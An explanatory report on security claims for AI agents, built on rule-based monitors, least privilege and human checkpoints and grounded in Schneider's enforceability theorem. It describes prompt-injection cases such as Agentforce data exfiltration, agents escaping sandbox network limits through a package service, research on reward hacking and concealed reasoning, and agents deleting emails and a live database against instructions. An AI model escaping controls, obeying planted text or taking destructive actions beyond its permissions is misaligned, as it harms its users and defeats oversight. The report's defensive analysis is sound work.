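# Using independent rule-based checks and human checkpoints as the basis of security claims for AI-assisted systems

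## What does it mean to rest a security claim on checks outside the model?

Organisations increasingly build software around AI language models, programs that have learned from very large bodies of text and that respond to an input with text, code or commands. A model that can also act through tools, for instance by sending email, running code or making payments, is an agent. Whoever deploys an agent has to justify to customers, auditors and regulators the claim that the system is secure, usually without being able to inspect fully how the model produces its output. One approach comes from older branches of engineering, which have long had to use parts they could not vouch for. Without assuming that the model will behave well, the organisation surrounds it with fixed rules, verification tools and people who can refuse its requests, and bases the security claim on those checks.

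A company might give part of its accounts work to such an agent. The agent reads incoming invoices and emails, works out who is asking for money and for what, and proposes payments, but it cannot pay anyone itself. A small conventional program looks up each payee and its bank account in the company's vendor register and compares the amount with the company's purchase order. If either check fails, the program refuses the payment. Otherwise, payments of up to 10,000 euros go out, and larger ones wait until a person in the accounts department approves or refuses them.

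Anyone can send this company an invoice, so anyone can put text in front of the model. This allows prompt injection, in which a model treats text planted in the data it reads as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it for interview. An invoice could carry a similar line saying that the supplier has changed banks. David C considers language models "inherently confusable" in this way, and advises designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards that contain no language model and constrain what the system can do.

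### Claims about a system and claims about a model

A security claim is a statement that others can challenge. It says that, under stated conditions, a system will not do a named harmful thing, or will do it no more often than a stated rate. For the payment assistant, a claim might be that over the next twelve months the system will send no money to a bank account missing from the vendor register, provided that only authorised staff can change the register. This is narrower than "our payments are secure" and gives a critic something specific to test.

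The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) formally defines a claim with the same parts. A claim is a true-or-false statement that an unambiguous property stays within limits for a set period and under set conditions, with a further limit on the uncertainty about whether it does. NIST took the wording from a 2019 international standard. Claims and the argument and evidence behind them remain the essential concepts in the edition that replaced it, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025).

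How often a harm may occur matters as much as what the harm is. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will not behave in certain harmful ways, or will do so very rarely, with "rarely" defined by a number such as once in a million demands. They welcome work that makes AI systems more reliable, but don't count it as assurance until someone can justify an upper bound on the failures.

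That justification normally takes the form of an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim to subclaims and evidence. NIST's entry for the term also requires explicit assumptions. In the payment example, the claim about unregistered accounts would need at least these subclaims: the checking program holds the only credentials for instructing the company's bank; it compares account numbers correctly; nothing can alter a payment between the check and the bank; and the model cannot change the program or the register. The evidence would include the bank's list of credentials, test results and access settings. One assumption would be that the bank carries out instructions as received.

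The only thing the subclaims require of the model is that it cannot reach the controls. A claim about the model's behavior would be, for example, that it ignores instructions hidden in invoices, or that it followed fewer than one in a hundred of them in a test. Either kind of claim can be true when the other is false. Even if the model follows every planted instruction and keeps proposing payments to a thief's account, the program will refuse them. And if an old online-banking login still works, somebody could use it to pay an unregistered account even if the model never follows a planted instruction.

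### What the argument distrusts and what it relies on

An untrusted component is a part of the system whose correct behaviour the security claim does not depend on. The model may be excellent, but the argument for the claim must hold even if the model does the worst it can. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) apply this standard in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, which compares defences for tool-using agents. Their most severe attacker controls the model completely, so that it always obeys and works through a library of attacks. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) likewise allows for an agent that misunderstands its task, follows a planted instruction or attempts arbitrary actions.

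The distrust extends to whatever else an attacker can influence. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a proposal for securing groups of agents that delegate work to one another, lists retrieved content, users' documents, tool outputs and messages from other agents as untrusted, along with the model's own output. The system may use all of these as data but not as authorisation. The practice predates language models. Bloomfield and Rushby compare it to the methods engineers used to fit commercial off-the-shelf software, and software "of uncertain pedigree", into critical applications.

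A security claim that doesn't rely on the model still relies on a trusted base, the parts that must work correctly for the claim to hold. Security engineers call this the trusted computing base, which NIST's entry for *trusted computing base (TCB)* defines as all the hardware, firmware and software mechanisms that enforce a security policy. "Trusted" here means relied upon, whether or not that reliance is justified. Aljumaily and colleagues include the program that blocks actions, its rules, the tools, the channel that carries approvals, and a component for taint tracking, which marks data from untrusted sources and follows where it goes. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes its design as a transfer of trust from the model to a small base that people can audit.

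For the payment assistant, the trusted base is larger than it looks. It includes the checking program and the vendor register, but also the purchase-order system, the bank credentials and the screen on which the approver reads a request. If the model writes the summary on that screen, the approver is relying on the model, which is then part of the trusted base again even though nobody decided it should be. The telecommunications glossary entry ATIS's *trusted computing base (TCB)* notes that correct enforcement of a policy depends on correct input of its parameters as well as on sound mechanisms. A clerk who types the wrong account number into the register can misdirect money even if the checking program has no flaws.

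### Rules, verification tools and people

A rule-based check is a program outside the model that applies a fixed set of rules, called its policy, and gives the same result for the same input and state. The check is a monitor if it inspects every proposed action before the action runs and can block it. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) repeats the classical requirements that such a monitor be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough for people to verify completely.

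Closing every way around a check is often the hardest part. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI, where agents ran in separate sandboxes with restricted network access during internal training and evaluation. The agents found that a shared service for fetching software packages would make internet requests on their behalf. They used it to get past the restrictions and went on to compromise infrastructure at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with no outside attacker directing them. The restrictions blocked direct connections but not requests made through the shared service. The forgotten online-banking login in the payment example is the same kind of gap.

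A monitor also needs something definite to inspect. An article from the technical publisher O'Reilly points out that if an agent produces the sentence "please approve the Acme invoice", only another language model can interpret it, which reintroduces the uncertainty. Consequential actions therefore have to arrive as structured requests with named fields. The payment assistant fills in a payee, an account, an amount and a purchase-order number, and the program looks those up in the company's records.

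Writing the same rules into the model's instructions leaves the untrusted component to enforce them on itself, so it does not produce a monitor. Such an instruction is a guardrail, a defence that depends on a model's judgement. A second AI model that screens the first one's output is also a guardrail. Guardrails may stop a great many attacks, but they cannot support a security claim that must hold without trusting any model.

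When the model produces an object such as a schedule, a piece of software or an engineering design, a tool can verify that object before anyone uses it. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that it then doesn't matter how the model came up with the design, provided that the design satisfies verification tools which engineers have built and assured in the conventional way. This requires a definition of a good result precise enough for a program to apply, and a tool that can handle the case at hand. For example, they note that an aerodynamic simulator may not work for a laterally asymmetric aeroplane. The payment example includes a modest check of this type, in which the model extracts an amount from a messy document and a program compares it with a record that the sender of the invoice could not write to.

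At a human checkpoint, an action waits until a person approves or refuses it. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) calls for explicit human confirmation before critical or irreversible actions, such as significant financial transactions. The person needs facts that have not passed through the model, time to review them, and real freedom to refuse. Even then, approval can become a formality because of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

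When any check refuses an action, the system needs what engineers call a safe state, such as a stopped train. Holding a payment is usually safe because paying a supplier a day late rarely does much damage. A car in motorway traffic has no equally simple safe state.

### Predictable checks can be wrong

Because rule-based checks are deterministic, testers can reproduce a verdict and trace it to a rule. Christodorescu and colleagues add that people can analyse an explicit policy against a specification, and that narrowing the set of permitted actions leaves every earlier prohibition in force as long as enforcement stays correct. Retraining a model does not guarantee that earlier prohibitions still hold.

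A program can still give the same wrong answer every time. In September 2025, researchers at the security firm Noma disclosed an attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. According to O'Reilly, instructions planted in an ordinary web form stayed in the customer database until an employee asked the agent to process the entry, and the agent then sent customer data to an outside server. A rule allowed the agent to send data only to domains on a permitted list, and it worked as written, but the list was out of date. It still included the server's domain, which the researchers had bought for about five dollars after its registration lapsed.

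That fault was in the data. Faults can also be in the code or in the rule itself, and a faulty rule is the most awkward case because enforcing it perfectly doesn't help. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* assumes that the policy faithfully represents what the user wants, and its guarantee doesn't cover unsafe actions that the policy permits. Harm from an action that every rule permits is called in-policy harm. Aljumaily and colleagues give the examples of a false statement in an authorised report and a phishing link in an email that the agent had permission to send. Similarly, if a registered vendor sent an invoice that matched a genuine purchase order but the goods never arrived, the payment assistant would let the invoice through. To catch this, the company would have to add a rule about delivery records or have somebody ask the warehouse.

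### What makes a check independent

A check that runs in a separate program may still not be independent. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss driverless cars in which a safety system vets the manoeuvres that the main system plans, but works from the same computed picture of the road. If the perception software misses a pedestrian, the safety system misses the pedestrian too and offers no protection. Separate sensors would give the check separate inputs. A cheaper option is to keep the same sensors but interpret their data with different software, which is separation of design.

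In an office, it also matters that different people carry out the checks. If the employee who enters vendors in the register also approves the large payments, one bribe or one misunderstanding can defeat both controls. An approver who reads only the model's summary is only partly independent, because a separate person is still working from the same input. The danger in each case is common-cause failure, which means two safeguards failing for the same reason. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate that two systems fail fully independently, although they think modest confidence in that independence is attainable.

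### "Safe AI" and "safe use of AI"

In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, Winther and Fredriksen (2025), two researchers at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, distinguish requiring an AI system to be safe from requiring people to use it safely. In their main example, AI can run a car's adaptive cruise control without becoming critical to safety if a separate collision-avoidance function, built from radar or lidar and simple rules, provides the protection. Nuclear plants have reactor trip systems for the same purpose, and railway signals go to "stop" when the signalling system detects certain faults. If the AI misbehaves with such a safety function in place, it triggers the function too often. The operator then has a reliability problem, which usually calls for much less rigorous evidence than a safety problem would.

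If the system has an independent safety function, the engineers must show that adding the AI does not interfere with it. Without one, they have the harder task of showing that a monitor detects in time when the system is leaving its safe bounds, that a conventional controller can then keep it safe, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can disable that controller. Winther and Fredriksen treat safe AI as one of the ways to achieve safe use.

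Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) go further in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, arguing that engineers should stop trying to align AI models, that is, to make the models themselves behave as intended, and should instead engineer systems that use them safely. They call the alignment of opaque models intractable. The case for outside checks depends only on the weaker premise that the organisation cannot currently demonstrate the model's good behaviour to the standard its security claim requires.

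Bloomfield and Rushby's longer report describes a spectrum between the two approaches, based on how much "credit" an assurance case takes for the AI. At one end, the case takes no credit for the model. An AI-controlled drone can be assured this way if a conventional navigation system detects that it is leaving its permitted airspace and a conventional guidance system takes over. At the other end, the case rests entirely on the model's own trustworthiness. Many systems fall in between because the check itself needs AI, as when a driverless car's safety system has to recognise what is on the road. Díaz and colleagues defend a mixture for a different reason: fixed controls lack context and can restrict a versatile agent too much, while a model's judgement cannot yet provide robust guarantees.

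How much credit the model gets depends on the claim, so one system can be at several points on the spectrum. The payment assistant's claim about unregistered accounts gives the model no credit. Under the present rules, a claim that the company pays only for goods it has received would have to rely on the model's reading of the correspondence or on the approver. Claims that contain a rate need particular care. If the approver misses some bad payments, the number that go out depends on how many the model proposes, so an argument that assumes the model will propose few gives it credit.

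## Why not rest the claim on the model itself?

Checks around a model cost money and slow the work down, so an organisation would save money and time if it could show that the model itself behaves well. In the payment example, it would have to show that the model never proposes paying a thief, or does so no more often than a stated rate. It might try to show this by examining the model's internal calculations, reading its written reasoning, testing it, or pointing to the instructions in its prompt.

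### Looking inside the model

A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, and no engineer wrote down the steps it takes from question to answer. Interpretability research tries to recover those steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this for one of its smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a simplified stand-in for the model, with parts that corresponded to recognisable concepts, traced which parts influenced which, and tested the resulting diagram by intervening in the original model. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found an internal step that represented Texas. Replacing it with a representation of California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento.

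A diagram of a model's calculation can be good evidence about how the model answered one question. But the researchers who used this method got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful diagrams left out part of the calculation. A security claim needs evidence about every input the system will meet, showing that none of them sets off a harmful mechanism.

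Inspecting a model is better at finding a fault than at showing that there is none. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find the problem. The three teams that could study the model's internals and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. However, the teams knew there was something to find, and the organisers knew what it was. An organisation that searches its own model and finds nothing can't tell whether the model is sound or the search was too weak.

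Researchers can also use a model's internal activity as a warning signal without fully understanding it. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in prompts with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activity into separate concepts. On unfamiliar kinds of prompt, it did worse than a much simpler classifier trained directly on the same activity. Such a classifier may well be useful, but the only way to know how often it misses something is to test it, so the argument still depends on testing.

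### Reading the model's reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. If that text reliably showed what led to the answer, a company could search it for signs that a planted instruction had influenced a payment.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how reliable a model's written reasoning is in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39%. They also trained models in settings where a faulty grader rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the fault on more than 99% of prompts, but in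 most settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mismatch in simple arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimated the rough size of the sum along one internal path and worked out the last digit along another. When asked how it got the answer, it described the standard method of carrying the one.

Written reasoning still has some value as evidence despite these results. A model can take a hint without writing anything down, but it may be unable to complete a long task without written steps. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues found that models had great difficulty hiding what they were doing on such tasks. Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) that reading the reasoning caught more misbehaviour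 than reading only actions and final answers.

The property is fragile, however. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, also at OpenAI, penalised a model during training whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model went on cheating but stopped writing about it. So the company has good reason to stop a payment if the payment assistant's reasoning mentions an instruction found in an invoice, but the absence of any such mention is only weak evidence that the payment is safe.

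### What a clean test can show

Testing is useful because it doesn't require anyone to understand the model, but showing that a failure is rare takes many trials.

Suppose that a model fails on each trial with probability p, and that the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a single failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the 95% upper bound, set that chance equal to 5%:

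(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than this, n trials without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty.

To support a claim of no more than one failure in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. For one in a million, it takes about three million. At one trial a minute, the first test lasts 50 hours and the second almost six years. Computers can run trials in parallel, but the tester still needs three million realistic invoices and a way to judge every result correctly. One failure in a planned run of n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n. If the developers then retrain the model to remove the fault, they have a new model and, strictly, must restart the count from zero.

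A bound of one in a thousand may also be less comforting than it sounds, because it allows up to 50 bad proposals a year at a company that handles 50,000 invoices.

All of this assumes that the trials are representative. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that this is hard to achieve even for ordinary software, because testers have to draw the cases at random from actual patterns of use, reproduce the real environment, and have grounds to believe that the future will resemble the past. It is harder still in security, because an attacker chooses the inputs. Testing a model on three thousand genuine invoices from last year reveals very little about how it will handle one that a thief writes next month after studying its responses. Testing with hostile invoices is worthwhile, but the 3/n rule then gives a bound only for attacks drawn from the same collection.

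Testing alone cannot practically establish the safety of the most dangerous systems. Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so rare that nobody expects one in the operating life of an aircraft type, which Bloomfield and Rushby translate into a rate of about one per billion hours (10^−9 per hour). They reason that after n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the odds of another n hours without one are about even. Supporting the required rate would therefore take about a billion hours of testing, or around 115,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need more than a century. These figures are for even odds, and the 95% bound would take three times as long.

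Airliners do get certified, because their engineers also know how the software works and have examined it for faults. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if this work justifies 95% confidence that a system has no faults, n hours of clean testing make another 10n clean hours likely, instead of another n. Operation can also begin with a small fleet. If the first aircraft of a type will fly 100,000 hours in their first year, 10,000 hours of clean testing are enough to begin with, and each year's clean record then helps to justify the next year's flying. This works only if the initial confidence is well founded, which requires understanding the design. For a language model, that understanding would have to come from interpretability, which cannot yet provide it.

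### Average and consistent performance

Test results are usually reported as averages, which can hide inconsistency that matters for security. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from leading providers on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were grouped into families of four close variants, and each was run several times. On a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% right. When passing a family required correct answers across the repeated tries and all four variants, the same five averaged 85.8%, with the lowest at 80.5%.

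The failures were mostly lapses rather than gaps in ability, since all five models scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough. But the percentages don't represent failure rates in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model in a panel of five had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which many office tasks don't need.

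The distinction itself carries over to security. If a model resists 97% of planted instructions and always fails on the same 3%, the company may be able to find out what those have in common and block them. If it instead fails at random 3% of the time, a thief who sends the same invoice a hundred times has about a 95% chance of getting through at least once.

Long tasks magnify small error rates in the same way. In *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026), a report for Fortune, the former OpenAI engineer Shyamal Anadkat warns that a system with 95% accuracy on each step becomes chaotic over 20 steps. If the errors are independent, it completes all 20 correctly only about 36% of the time.

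### Two agents that had instructions

The easiest way to control a model's behavior is to tell it what not to do. Two incidents in early 2026 show that such instructions provide little support for a security claim.

In February, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her main email inbox. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 emails. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

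The agent had behaved well for weeks in a test inbox, but Goldman reports, from Yue's account, that it lost the original instruction in the real one. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, attributes this to context compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a long session because the model can hold only a limited amount of text at once. Yue's real inbox was larger than the test one, so if that explanation is right, the test did not include the condition that caused the failure.

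The system lacked a program between the agent and the mailbox to hold every deletion until Yue approved it. Her instruction was not a dependable human checkpoint because it relied on the model to retain it, then stop and wait. A login that could read and label mail but not delete it would also have protected her, and so would a stop button that worked from her phone.

The second incident, on 24 April, did more damage. PocketOS, a small company, makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes how the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test version of that software when it ran into a credential problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, using an access token it had found in an unrelated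 file. The volume turned out to hold the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said that the agent had explicit safety rules in its configuration. One rule, which ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* quotes from the agent's later explanation, prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, but the command that deleted the database went to Railway, so read literally, the rule did not cover it. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* describes the rule more broadly, as a prohibition on destructive commands. Many people took the agent's explanation, which included the line Live Science used as its headline, as a confession. But it is reasoning written after the event, and is no better a guide to the cause than the reasoning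 that Chen and colleagues tested.

Two checks outside the model were missing. The first was a limit on what the token could do. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, Crane said that PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web domains, and that nothing had warned the company that the token could also delete stored data. The second was a delay before a deletion became permanent. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, explains that anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same command sent by a program took effect immediately and permanently. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to commands sent by programs. Either check would have prevented the loss, however badly the model reasoned.

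Accounts of the recovery differ. TechRepublic reported that PocketOS restored its database from a three-month-old backup. Abdelwahab writes that Railway recovered all of the customer's data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* also reports that the deleted data came back. Railway kept separate disaster backups off site, which PocketOS had not known it could count on. Those backups probably explain the fuller recovery.

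Instructions are still worth writing, since they may prevent many mistakes, but in both incidents they failed without any attacker at work.

### The case for trusting the model anyway

Someone who works on alignment can accept all of this and still object that an organisation must trust the model to some extent. A rule against paying unregistered accounts is easy to write, but nobody can list every way a letter to a supplier might mislead or a piece of software might be subtly bad. In-policy harm, meaning harm that breaks no rule, will always remain, and it grows as organisations give agents broader work. Bloomfield and Rushby concede much of this. They write that for general-purpose agents it is not easy to specify a correct result or check for one, and that people fall back on "I know it when I see it".

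Another part of the objection is that an assurance case that gives the model no credit cannot reflect the reduction in risk from a better model. Suppose a reviewer catches nine in ten bad payments. If the model proposes 1,000 bad payments a year, 100 go out. If better training cuts the proposals to 10, only one goes out, even though the reviewer is no better than before.

A capable model may also find ways around the checks. The agents in the OpenAI incident got out through a package service that nobody had thought of as an exit. Every set of checks has some gap like that, and a model that isn't looking for gaps is less likely to find one. On this view, alignment protects the checks as well as the systems behind them. If an organisation has to trust the model anyway, it should invest in making the model more trustworthy and be able to count the results as evidence.

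Bloomfield and Rushby argue that training a model to suppress harmful outputs is bound to remain imperfect, because a model has a huge number of defects, each of them rare. Developers learn little about the rest by removing the ones that testers find. They also argue for starting with the application rather than the model, because how dangerous a mistake is depends on what the system is for. The same model might draft birthday greetings in one company and adjust drug doses in another, so an organisation has to identify the hazards of its own application before it can decide how reliable anything needs to be.

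Where no simple rule can check the model, they would use a separate AI system to do it. This checker should differ from the model and be demonstrably more reliable. Simpler systems should guard the checker in turn, with conventional software at the end of the chain. For harms that still get through, they rely on resilience, meaning the organisation's or society's ability to recover.

This reply makes a strong case for where to begin, but a weaker one for where trust in a model can end. If an AI checker has to judge whether a letter is misleading, the claim still depends on trusting a model, and someone has to show that the checker is more reliable than the agent it checks. Opaque internals and the 3/n rule make that difficult too, though it may be easier because a checker with one narrow task is simpler to test than an agent with many. In their longer report, Bloomfield and Rushby accept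 that both approaches have merit when done well, which is a softer position than their call to stop trying to align models.

Some of their case is also out of date. In October 2025 they wrote that everything a language model does is a "hallucination", since otherwise it would be a search engine over its training data. They also thought artificial general intelligence was a long way off, because current technology was far from "real intelligence". Barely a year later, Kelly and colleagues opened their paper with a gold-medal performance at the world finals of university programming, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid motion, and a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. A search engine could not have retrieved these results, because they did not yet exist. An organisation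 that assumes its model is too limited to find a way round a badly designed check is relying on an outdated view of the technology.

These results weaken the predictions more than they weaken the argument about assurance. Mathematicians can accept a proof in Lean without trusting the model that wrote it, because a separate program has checked it. Kelly and colleagues found lapses on easy questions in the same generation of models that produced such results. Greater ability strengthens the case for alignment work, since a capable model with bad aims would be far more dangerous to contain, but it still does not establish an upper bound on how often the model will fail.

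An organisation can therefore give a model credit if it states how much and on what evidence. If the payment assistant's model has handled 3,000 representative cases without proposing a bad payment, the company may assume a rate of one bad payment in a thousand for cases of that kind. The model being new and capable would not justify assuming one in a million, and the company cannot apply the tested rate to invoices written by a thief.

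## What can a rule-based check enforce, and what can it not?

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would be writing their own programs for it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), an expert panel's report, said that every known team of testers sent to break into such systems had succeeded. The panel still thought these tests were poor evidence of security, because a system might be insecure even if a team found no way in.

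The panel recommended building systems around a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device. It compares each attempt with a list of what the program's user is allowed to do. The monitor between an AI agent and its tools applies the same idea to payments and emails.

In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, Anderson (1972) set three requirements for a security mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, because anyone who can alter it can switch off the protection. It must run on every access, and any program allowed to skip it becomes part of the mechanism and has to meet the same standard. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, which Anderson equates with being small enough to prove correct.

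A Honeywell operating system of the time failed on all three. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended that check whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf. Counting the whole operating system as the monitor didn't help, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions and attackers had already broken into it several times.

Checking every action an AI agent takes is still difficult. Many companies put the check in a gateway between the agent's software and the servers that provide its tools. *guardscope* (2026), a study of which actions such controls can check, points out that actions bypass the gateway when the agent's software starts a tool server on its own machine or when code run by the agent opens a network connection directly. A monitor in the core of the operating system observes nearly every action but doesn't record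 the content of messages. A company may therefore need checks in both places.

### Least privilege

A monitor enforces whatever list it has, so a carelessly written list permits too much. Security engineers had set down the principle of least privilege by the mid-1970s: each user and program should have only the access that its task requires. The payment assistant needs to read invoices, look up vendors and propose payments, but not to edit the vendor register. The token that let a coding agent delete PocketOS's database violated this principle, because the company wanted it only for managing web domains.

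Narrow permissions limit the damage from a mistake or an attack, and leave less to examine in the assurance case. Listing what is allowed and refusing everything else also helps. If somebody forgets an entry, the system blocks a legitimate action and a user complains, whereas an entry missing from a list of prohibitions lets a harmful action through, possibly unnoticed.

### Schneider's theorem

Organisations also want rules about secrecy, the order of actions, and whether the work gets done. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which of these a monitor can enforce.

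He treats a run of a system as a sequence of steps, which may go on forever. The monitor inspects each step of a single run just before it happens and ends the run if that step would break the policy. It has no information about future steps or about other runs the system might have produced. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way.

Write OK(r) for "run r complies with the policy". Schneider derives three conditions that any policy must meet if such a monitor is to enforce it:

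- **Each run counts separately.** The monitor has only the present run to go on, so the system must comply exactly when OK(r) is true of every run r that it can produce.
- **Later steps cannot repair a violation.** Suppose the steps so far, t, break the policy, but some continuation s would put things right. The system might halt before s happens, so the monitor has to stop it at t. If OK(t) is false, then OK(t followed by s) must be false for every s.
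- **Every violation shows up in finite time.** The monitor has to act at some particular moment. If OK(r) is false for an endless run r, it must already be false for some finite opening part of r.

Policies that meet all three conditions are safety properties. The term is narrower than everyday "safety" and means that a specified bad thing never happens. Any violation must be complete within finitely many steps and impossible to undo later. No monitor of this kind can exactly enforce a policy that is not a safety property. The proof does not depend on how the monitor reaches its verdicts, so the limit also applies when the monitor is a language model.

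Many useful rules qualify. The payment assistant's main rule does, because a payment to an unregistered account breaks it at a definite moment. Limits on running totals also qualify. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives the example of a daily cap on transfers to any one recipient, which a monitor can enforce by keeping a sum for each recipient and day. Schneider's result also implies that several monitors on the same run enforce all of their policies, so a company can add rules one at a time.

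The monitor must also be able to compute its verdict. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove that a monitor can block every forbidden sequence of actions without blocking any permitted one only if an algorithm can decide which sequences are forbidden. A policy that just lists the harmful actions meets this condition. But if a guard has to predict what a program will do by reading it before it runs, no algorithm can always get the answer right. The proof does not show how often such a guard would err in practice, but it is a reason to check an agent's actions as they happen rather than predict them from the code it has written.

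### "No Send after FileRead"

Schneider represents a monitor as an automaton, a machine that is always in one of a set of states and moves between them by fixed rules. His first example prohibits sending any message after reading a file, and needs only two states.

The automaton starts in the state "no file read". Reading a file moves it to "file read", and any other step leaves it where it is. In the "file read" state, every step except sending a message is allowed and leaves the state unchanged. That state has no rule for sending a message, so an attempt to send one ends the run.

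Suppose that "file" here means a confidential file, and that an agent is preparing a summary of salaries:

| Step the agent proposes | State before | Verdict | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email a colleague that the summary is coming | No file read | Allowed | No file read |
| Open the confidential salary file | No file read | Allowed | File read |
| Add up the salaries | File read | Allowed | File read |
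| Email the total to an outside address | File read | Run stopped | None |

The monitor allows the first email and blocks the last because the file was opened in between. It doesn't inspect the text of either email, so once the file is open, it would also block an email about lunch.

The automaton is easy to check, but making sure that "Send" covers every way of sending is hard. Schneider warns that some of these ways may be buried deep in the system. An agent might put the total in a calendar invitation, a shared document or the address of a web page it requests. The automaton's state also has to last as long as the agent's memory. If the agent can save the salaries in its notes and start a new session in the state "no file read", it can then email them.

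Real policies are much longer. The policy that *Tether* (2026) uses to test its monitor has 24 rules and many lists of permitted items and exemptions. Users can specify a bad state, such as secret data reaching the agent, and a program tries to prove that the rules make it unreachable or to find a sequence of actions that leads there. This can reveal mistakes in how the rules interact, but only those that lead to a bad state somebody thought to specify.

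### Leaks that no single run reveals

The company wants the agent not to reveal the file's contents. The two-state automaton enforces a stricter rule, and Schneider's theorem explains why. Whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the agent would have sent if the secret had been different, and a monitor watching one run cannot observe that.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this to an assistant that arranges meetings. The assistant is allowed to tell other people when its user is free or busy, but not why. Suppose the user has the same free slots in two different weeks. In one week, the user has an ordinary meeting on Tuesday morning, and the assistant offers Tuesday afternoon. In the other, the Tuesday meeting is a confidential job interview, and the assistant offers Thursday. Both offered slots are free, but someone who knows the assistant's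 habits could work out that something unusual is happening on Tuesday.

The policy therefore has to cover pairs of runs, requiring the same offers whenever the request and the free slots are the same. Any single run complies, since it can't conflict with itself. If a monitor judges each run separately and never stops a compliant one, it can't stop any run under this policy, so it misses every violation. Pandey and colleagues also showed such cases to nine language models. The models approved almost all the individual actions but flagged the problem when they saw the two runs together.

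A company can still enforce a stricter rule in place of the one it wants. It could block every offer once the assistant has opened the details of an event, but this would block offers even when the assistant ignored those details. Taint tracking is less restrictive because it blocks a message only if the message contains marked data. Here it would miss the leak, since the message contains none of the marked text and reveals the secret only through the choice of day. Schneider notes that the extreme case is a rule that permits nothing, which prevents all leaks but makes the system useless.

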